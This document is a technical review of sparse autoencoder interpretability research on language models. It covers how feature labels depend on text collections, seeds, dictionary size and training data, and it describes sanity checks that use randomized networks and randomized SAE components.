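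Comparing two text collections can lead to the same mistake. Researchers often look for reasoning features by finding those more active in step-by-step solutions than in other text. But the solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "but". Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) inserted a few of each feature's typical tokens into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the supposed reasoning features across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

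For the features that passed this test, a language model wrote texts that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it no longer activated them. None of the features met all the researchers' criteria. These criteria are strict, since a feature has to keep responding to reasoning when the vocabulary and style change. A model could also represent reasoning through many features together. But the experiments show that a large difference in a feature's activation between two collections isn't enough to justify the label "reasoning".

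Estimates of how many labels are correct vary widely. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked 200 Neuronpedia features by hand. The examples for 155 of them had no coherent pattern, and 22 of the other 45 had inaccurate labels. That left 23 features, or 11.5%, with both a coherent pattern and a correct label. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts each inspected about 140 to 170 cases, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of 16,384 Gemma 2 features. This method rated 45% to 51% of the features as well explained. The classifier's ratings agreed poorly with a more careful check, so this higher estimate is uncertain. Differences in features and standards could also explain some of the gap.

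When the same study replaced the experts with cut-offs on automated scores, the cut-offs classified 58% of the features with incoherent activations as well explained. The experts also found an error that can't be seen by studying one feature at a time. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but seemed to exclude "state", which activated a second feature. That exception would never appear in the first feature's top examples.

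### Wider samples and effects on the output

Top examples show only a feature's strongest activations. Suppose a feature is strongest on "Paris" but weakly active on every other city. Its top examples suggest the label "Paris", while a sample across the range of activations suggests "cities". Paulo and colleagues compared these two ways of choosing examples on more than 500 features. Labels from top examples were better at ruling out passages that didn't activate the feature, but they missed more of its weaker activations. Sampling across the range gave higher average scores, although some labels were too broad to be useful.

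A wider sample from one collection can't correct for what that collection leaves out. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing a label on several collections. The collections have to stay separate, because if they are merged, the text that activates the neuron most strongly may come mainly from one of them, and the label will then describe only that collection's pattern. Disagreement between collections is also hard to interpret, because a feature that is active only in computer code should look different on GitHub and Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore put more weight on disagreement between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text.

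Another remedy is to also use the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with an activation. TokenChange strengthens the feature while the model processes random passages, then records which tokens' scores change most. An explainer then turns either list of tokens into a description.

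The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers strengthened either the feature or one of two random features while the model wrote texts, and a judge had to match the description to the right texts. Top-example labels generally did better on the input test and output-based descriptions on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods usually gave the best results on both tests.

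One feature's top examples were about competition in business, and strengthening the feature made the model write about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature represents expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither result suggests alone.

The output-based methods also depend on a reference. VocabProj can describe a feature only with vocabulary tokens, and it can return nonsense for a direction that later layers have to process first, as happened with the function vectors that Nadaf studied. TokenChange uses those later layers, but its result may depend on the passages it is run on, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues drew from the Pile. But both methods can describe features that no passage in a collection activates. Gur-Arieh's team used such descriptions to write inputs for features that had seemed "dead", and some of those inputs activated the features.

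## Sparse autoencoders trained more than once on the same model

In the previous section, the neurons and features stayed the same while their labels changed with the text collection. The features can also change if researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) more than once on the same model. They depend on the SAE's random starting values, its dictionary size and the text collection used to train it.

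### Why researchers learn a dictionary

A residual stream with 512 entries has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more than 512 concepts by using directions that overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces contain many such directions, and the overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But if every activation is the sum of a few directions from a long list, researchers may be able to work out the list from a large number of activations. Some hoped to find what *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls canonical units, a unique and complete set whose members can't be split into smaller parts.

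### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activation, *ĥ*:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each feature has an encoder direction, which is a row of *E*, and a decoder direction, which is a column of *D*. For GPT-2 small, *h* has 768 entries and *z* may have 16,384.

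The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, while TopK keeps only the *k* largest values. A ReLU SAE is trained to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ*z*ᵢ

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ sets the penalty on the total strength. TopK doesn't need the penalty because it limits the number of active features directly. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise training could halve the strengths and double the decoder directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

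This loss rewards accurate reconstructions from few features. It doesn't reward a feature for matching a human concept or for affecting the model's output.

### Two dictionaries for the same six points

Suppose the activations are six points on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Dictionary A has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

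Each dictionary has a separate feature for each of three points and can build each of the other three by adding the features on either side of it. For the point at 60 degrees, dictionary A adds (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) to get (0.5, 0.87). Both dictionaries can rebuild all six points exactly, with an average of 1.5 active features and a total strength of 1.5 per point. But no feature in A has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in B.

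Rotating the picture by 60 degrees turns A into B and leaves the set of points unchanged. Both dictionaries can therefore reach the same loss, even if the encoder only finds approximate strengths. The random starting values determine which one a researcher gets.

### A different random seed

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much real SAEs depend on the random seed, the number that determines their starting values. The SAEs they compared received the same activations in the same order. Since features come in no fixed order, the researchers first had to match them:

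1. Pair each decoder direction in the first SAE with a different one in the second, so that the average cosine is as high as possible.
2. Do the same for the encoder directions.
3. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

By this rule, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

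Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test. Its closest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone with only the other SAE might have concluded that the model doesn't represent these abbreviations.

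The overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. In the 2026 version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that this is because SAE training has many local optima, and TopK may add to the problem because a tiny change in an activation can abruptly replace one active feature with another.

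However, ReLU doesn't guarantee stability. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained ReLU SAEs with 512 features on small networks that solve physics equations. Matched features from different seeds had an average cosine of about 0.35. This is only slightly better than chance, since in 128 dimensions the nearest of 512 random directions to a given feature would typically have a cosine just under 0.3 with it. These SAEs had 77 to 141 active features per input, a large share of a small dictionary, which may explain part of the difference from GPT-2.

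The training objective also affects how much an SAE's features vary between seeds. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained some SAEs to preserve GPT-2's output instead of its activations. These SAEs had quite different features from one seed to the next, while ordinary ReLU SAEs had similar ones. Dictionaries with quite different features can therefore preserve a model's output about equally well.

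Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. But this is the average cosine between matched decoder directions, not the share of features that match. The average would be 0.80 if, for example, 70% of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.33. The paper also attributes the 30% overlap to standard SAEs, although Paulo and Belrose found it with TopK SAEs.

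### Stable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. A feature reappears in another SAE if that SAE has a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own is at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

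About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average feature reappeared in roughly 75% of the other SAEs. This rate is much higher than the overlap Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the encoder directions don't have to match. The two studies also used different models and layers.

The researchers compared the importance of the two groups by removing features from the reconstruction. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing the stable ones.

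The two groups also had different labels. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the labels for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Someone who studies meaning rather than spelling may therefore be less affected by seed dependence than one would expect from the 30% overlap, although changing the seed can also remove useful features, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

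The unstable features from one SAE still lay in much the same subspace as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different axes within a shared region, as in the example with six points. They tested this on artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The independent features reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time.

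Some real concepts may have this structure. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features for the days of the week whose activations form a circle. A circle has no natural pair of axes, so two training runs could reasonably divide it differently.

But the shared region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, was 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The unstable features therefore occupy about 450 to 500 dimensions, which leaves many ways to choose those features. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises from a choice of axes.

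They also compared types of SAE on the same layer. JumpReLU, included in the table, gives each feature its own learned threshold for becoming active.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

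The ReLU SAE was more stable than a TopK SAE with about the same accuracy, but it needed almost three times as many active features. JumpReLU matched the accuracy of the larger TopK setting with a third as many unstable features, though it used slightly more active features. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

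### A larger dictionary

Leask and colleagues varied dictionary size by training eight SAEs on one GPT-2 layer, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They compared the SAEs by "stitching", which means inserting a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

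In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 features. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it, and the smaller SAE was considerably worse at reconstructing activations where this feature was active.

Other features in the larger SAE divided up what the smaller one already represented, which is called feature splitting. In an earlier example that Leask and colleagues cite, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

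Features can also combine. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1). The small dictionary rebuilds it with two features of strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A "blue square" feature of length 1 points along (0.71, 0.71) and needs a strength of only 1.41. Training favours the combined feature because it lowers the ReLU penalty by 29% and fills one of a TopK SAE's *k* places instead of two.

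To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. This meta-SAE broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini had to choose which of five features a set of parts described, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

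The parts are therefore informative, but they may not be the model's basic units either. The meta-SAE is another learned dictionary whose size the researchers chose, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

A specific feature can also take over some of the cases that a general feature should cover, which researchers call feature absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. This would explain why the feature in the previous section was active on words beginning with "sta" but not on "state".

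Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes for their task. They studied only two language models and none of the largest SAEs. But a larger dictionary is unlikely to fix this, because training for sparsity favors features that combine others whenever the dictionary has room for them.

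### Different training text

An SAE with a limited number of features benefits most from those that reduce its error often. If a concept occurs in a share *f* of tokens and its feature removes a squared error of *s*² each time, the feature lowers the average error by *fs*². Suppose requests that a chatbot should refuse change the activation twice as much as some other concept but occur a hundredth as often. A feature for these requests then lowers the average error only 4/100 as much as a feature for the other concept, and training may never produce one.

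*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) tested how the choice of training text affects SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. The researchers trained one SAE on general text from the Pile and another on conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. The target was the refusal direction, which is the average activation after harmful instructions minus the average after harmless ones.

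It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to rebuild this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The chat SAE's most important feature for the task was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The Pile SAE's three most important features included one for line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE also had a feature for mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb", but removing its direction from the model's activations was less effective at stopping refusals than removing the chat feature's direction.

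Standard quality measures showed little sign of this. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE explained 75%, a much smaller gap than the one on the behaviour the researchers cared about.

The training text mattered more than the version of the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but they used ReLU SAEs, which usually depend less on the seed.

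Gerasimov and colleagues also cite the option of using text generated by the model itself. This reportedly makes features more consistent across seeds, perhaps because outside text includes material unfamiliar to the model. But the generated text wouldn't necessarily contain more examples of a rare behaviour such as refusal.

### When a concept has no feature

In the example with six points, dictionary A has no feature at 60 degrees but can rebuild the point there perfectly from two other features. A search of the dictionary for a concept at 60 degrees would fail even though the activations contain it. The Pile SAE similarly spread the refusal direction over many features. A search can also miss a concept that lies in the part of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild.

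Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, ran such a search on Qwen3-1.7B. When the model can't answer a question, it either refuses or confabulates, confidently giving a wrong answer. On 784 questions, it refused 147 times and gave 402 wrong answers. A linear classifier used the activation just before the answer to predict whether the model would refuse or confabulate. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only information about the question.

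Kazei then searched an SAE with 32,768 features. Several features were connected with refusals, including ones for hedging, official language, politeness and apologies. One corresponded to the word "As", which opens the model's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Pushing the activation along this feature's direction made a refusal opening the most likely next token in all 30 test cases. For confabulations, the strongest candidate features tracked only the topic or phrasing.

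Kazei warns that "absence of a dictionary feature is not absence of signal". The SAE explained only half of the variance in these activations and was trained on the base version of the model rather than the version under study. A different dictionary or layer might have given another result.

The classifier doesn't prove that the model has a hidden signal for confabulation either. It only has to distinguish confabulations from refusals, and it can do that by recognising an upcoming refusal. Kazei suggests that Qwen3-1.7B tries to answer by default and confabulates when the fact is missing, so confabulation may have no state of its own. Consistent with this, the model's activations predicted whether an answer would be correct at most about 3 points better than information about the question did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 24.9 points on a different question set, so it would be worth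 searching that model for a confabulation signal too.

A classifier trained on labelled examples is therefore a useful second test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studied whether Gemma 2's activations indicate that a question is answerable. Within a given type of question, classifiers on the residual stream did better than SAE features. The SAE captured this information poorly even though it was available in the activations.

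Training more SAEs can also help find features that a single run misses. If a feature appears in a quarter of runs, one SAE will miss it 75% of the time, but nine independent SAEs will all miss it only 0.75⁹ ≈ 7.5% of the time. This doesn't help if the training text hardly contains the concept, because then every run may miss it.

### More stable dictionaries and what they cost

One approach is to train two SAEs in parallel and penalise differences between their features, which doubles the compute needed for training. Braun and colleagues made their output-preserving SAEs stable by also requiring them to preserve the activations in later layers. Their two output-preserving methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary SAEs.

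Archetypal SAEs require every feature to be a weighted average of real data points. Early results suggested that this made features much more stable across training runs. But according to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the runs behind those results all started from the same cluster centres, so they would have resembled each other anyway. In that paper's tests, the restriction did not make features stabilise faster. A similar problem affects comparisons within Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in the collection.

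Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized large weights in the SAE. In TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model, the share of live features that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the dictionary unused. At one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 features stayed live. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The researchers suspect that training a smaller SAE would give much of the same benefit.

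They also found that the success rate of steering rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, they tested only features with a valid label, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the penalised SAE had none. If we count those as failures, the success rate is 8.0%.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) changes how each feature's encoder and decoder directions relate. Ignoring the constants *b* and *c*, an SAE with a single feature, whose encoder direction is *e* and decoder direction is *d*, rebuilds an activation *h* as (*e* · *h*)*d*. This equals *h* only if *h* is a multiple of *d* and *e* · *d* = 1. In ordinary SAEs, many features have a product *e* · *d* near 1, but a second group of features has products near 0, and these usually lack counterparts in other SAEs.

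Their method fixes the product at 1. If *d* = (1, 0) and a training step would set the encoder direction to (0.4, 0.5), the method adds 0.6 × *d* to get (1, 0.5). In the researchers' tests on two small models, this made features more similar across seeds, left almost none unused and improved the reconstruction, without extra computation. The method doesn't address the effects of dictionary size or training text.

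Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an ordinary SAE. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs first. The further training also made some of the features less stable, which suggests that directions that rarely reappear can still help with reconstruction.

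### The model's own units or one useful description

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Song and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for dictionaries that reappear in every training run. Otherwise, researchers have to interpret the features again after each run, and others can't easily replicate the findings.

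Their case rests partly on a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. It assumes that:

1. every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* features;
2. two different sets of strengths, each with at most *k* non-zero entries, never produce the same activation;
3. the data include a sufficiently varied set of combinations.

Any two dictionaries that meet these conditions are then the same, apart from the order and scaling of their features. The example with six points breaks the second condition. Dictionary A can produce the point at 60 degrees by adding its features at 0 and 120 degrees, or by using its feature at 240 degrees with a strength of −1. (An SAE can't use negative strengths, but the theorem allows them.)

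Real SAEs don't meet the first condition, since the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 left roughly 10% or more of the variance unexplained. The third condition, as stated in the theorem, also can't be met in practice. For a dictionary of *n* features, the theorem uses a set of examples whose size is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. With 16,384 features and *k* = 64, that size is a number with more than 360 digits. In an artificial test with 16 features and *k* = 3, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but a TopK SAE recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 from only 50,000. Far fewer examples than the formula gives can therefore be enough, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are enough for a real model.

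The best evidence that SAEs discover something about the model comes from stable features, which reappear when training begins from different starting values. These features carry most of the useful signal, and their share falls sharply when researchers train the SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. But the training method can also make a feature stable. If the sparsity rule favours a "blue square" feature, that feature may appear in every run even though the model represents colour and shape separately. The runs also use the same training text, so stability across seeds doesn't show that a feature would reappear with different text.

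Interventions can show that a direction affects the model, but they may not identify one direction as the one the model itself uses. Kazei compared the refusal feature's direction with the classifier's direction and a direction optimised to produce refusal openings. The three were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing activations far enough along any of them turned most confabulations into answers with a refusal opening. Only about a third of those answers were real refusals, the same share as when Kazei made the model start with the usual opening words of a refusal.

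## Sparse autoencoders fitted to random networks and random directions

An SAE's stable features are much rarer when the model has random weights, but the scores researchers usually report for the SAE can stay almost the same. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In the largest model, labels for the SAE's features scored about as well as labels for a trained model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead.

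Both experiments are null controls. Random weights remove everything the model has learned, while random features remove part of what the SAE has learned.

A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread points out that activations reflect both the text and what the model does with it, so an interesting feature could come from either. To separate the two, the researchers shuffled the numbers inside each weight matrix of a one-layer model and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to parts of code or mathematical text that seemed arbitrary to the researchers. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

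### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Input vector for a token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | Learned, the same every time |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Gaussian noise | Learned, the same every time |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Gaussian noise | Random, the same every time |
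| Step 0 | As they were before training | Random, the same every time |
| Control | As trained | Random, different every time |

The Gaussian noise had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix it replaced. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the activation has entries. They then sampled 100 features per SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to label them and to score the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

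In Pythia 6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained versions. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens didn't change the overall pattern.

The randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations, measured by explained variance and cosine similarity. The researchers then measured how well a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, but this is only meaningful for the trained version, because a random network predicts badly with or without the replacement.

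A poor dictionary can also get good label scores. On Pythia 1B, the researchers trained SAEs with only twice as many features as the activation has entries and four features active at a time. These explained much less of the variance than the earlier SAEs, but their labels scored about as well.

### How structure in the text survives random layers

Every occurrence of "trainers" enters a random network as the same vector, and the network then applies the same random operations to it. The result is consistent, so an SAE can learn a feature for it, even though later layers make no meaningful use of it.

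Heap and colleagues show this for a single matrix. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions plus noise, *x* = *Dz* + *ε*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most of the strengths in *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *Wε*

The strengths are the same and only the directions have changed. If "trainers" is (1, 0), "papers" is (0, 1) and the rows of *W* are (2, −1) and (1, 3), the directions for the two words become (2, 1) and (−1, 3). A dictionary with those two directions works as well as the original.

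A transformer also has nonlinear steps, and attention mixes in vectors from other positions. But the residual stream carries the input vector forward, so some information about the token's identity can remain after many layers.

Random layers may also add structure. The researchers passed artificial data through a random two-layer network. Beforehand, data built from a few active features were much easier to describe sparsely than Gaussian noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network makes even noise look sparse. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

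The control shows that consistent inputs matter a lot. It has all the trained weights, yet its labels scored far worse than those from random networks in which each token kept the same vector. The low score also makes it less likely that the scorer relied on a shortcut like the one Chen found in fuzzing tests, where the position of the marked token can reveal the answer. If it had, the control should have scored well too.

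The paper's appendix has nine sample features from the randomised versions of Pythia 6.9B. In the examples shown, each responds to one token, such as "trainers", "papers", "tasks" or "small". These features are easy to interpret and reflect a real regularity in the text, but they did not come from training the language model. The automatic labels sometimes described the features poorly. One feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a company, but its label described people or entities with authority over something.

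To measure this difference, the researchers calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised ones it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way.

Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, since the control had high entropy and almost unusable labels. But only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Averaging the label scores hides these features, because an accurate label like "trainers" counts as much as one for a concept that many words can express.

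### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, mostly at layer 12, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each feature's direction keeps its random starting value, while the encoder learns when the feature should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.
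- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions, which determine what activates each feature, stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The evaluation had four tests. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations. The interpretability score is the accuracy of a feature's label on the detection test, which uses whole passages. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how well that feature classifies new texts. Causal editing replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

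The paper's main results, with the baseline first, are 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing, and 0.79 and 0.85 for explained variance.

These figures come from the best baseline on each test. The table below gives the separate results for BatchTopK, a type of SAE that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. Here it averages 160 active features per token.

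| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, random with the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
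| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the full SAE on every measure. Among the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder is best at editing and reconstruction, and the completely frozen one is best at probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the full SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the tests could easily have missed real differences in the rest.

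### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder can still learn features that point substantially toward meaningful directions. Let *r* be a feature's random starting direction and *f* a meaningful direction perpendicular to it. The direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with *r*, so the rule allows it. Its cosine with *f* is 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

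Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any random starting direction has a cosine of 0.8 with a given meaningful direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a close match by chance, but training could still produce a cosine of 0.6. They chose the 0.8 limit because a full SAE's directions also stayed close to their starting values early in training, when the SAE had already reached most of its final explained variance.

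As the limit on how far the directions can move tightens, the causal editing score falls from 0.728 to 0.681, and it drops to 0.562 when they can't move at all. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score 0.5 (0 on the first part and 1 on the second). Above that baseline, the uniformly random frozen decoder gains 0.062, about 28% of the full SAE's gain of 0.220. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so the test has little power to separate good dictionaries from bad ones there.

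Interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.88 in the paper's main text therefore shows that an SAE can learn interpretable activation patterns while its decoder directions stay fairly close to random. When the activation patterns came from random directions, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Some features should be interpretable even then, because the model itself is trained. In BERT, too, the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction usually shared a pattern.

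The probing result casts more doubt on the test. Among tens of thousands of features, one will probably correlate with any given concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, reports a score of 0.65 for the raw coordinates of the residual stream at the same layer of Gemma. A full SAE's 0.72 is only slightly better than using no learned dictionary.

### A test with known features

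Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct average number active. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly the most common ones.

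These results show that an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong features, but not how often this happens in language models. The artificial task has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a higher density than in the Gemma SAEs in the table, which used 160 in 2,304. On an easier task, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at a time, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs could recover the features almost perfectly with the right sparsity penalty.

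TopK's success shows that the crowded data contained enough information to find the features, at least when all were equally common. But it doesn't make TopK a safe choice for real models, because on Gemma the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive with the full SAE as those of the other types.

### Tests on which trained models do better

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own comparison of trained and random networks. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia 1B, using the finished model and its step-0 version. The SAEs on the trained model did better on most tests:

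| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Trained model clearly better |
| Removing a misleading correlation | Trained model clearly better |
| Preserving the model's output, relative to removing the activations | Trained model clearly better |
| Label accuracy | Trained model slightly better |
| Disrupting one class without affecting others | Random model better |

To test whether SAE features can help remove a misleading correlation, the researchers train a classifier on texts about male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender along with profession. They then remove the SAE features most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising profession. On this test and sparse probing, SAEs trained on the random model do about as well as the raw residual stream, or worse.

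Some of this advantage comes from the model rather than the SAE. Classifiers that could use the whole residual stream were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the trained model had more for an SAE to find. The 84% accuracy also shows that a lot of information about a text's topic survives random layers. Still, these tests give different results for trained and random models, as a useful test should.

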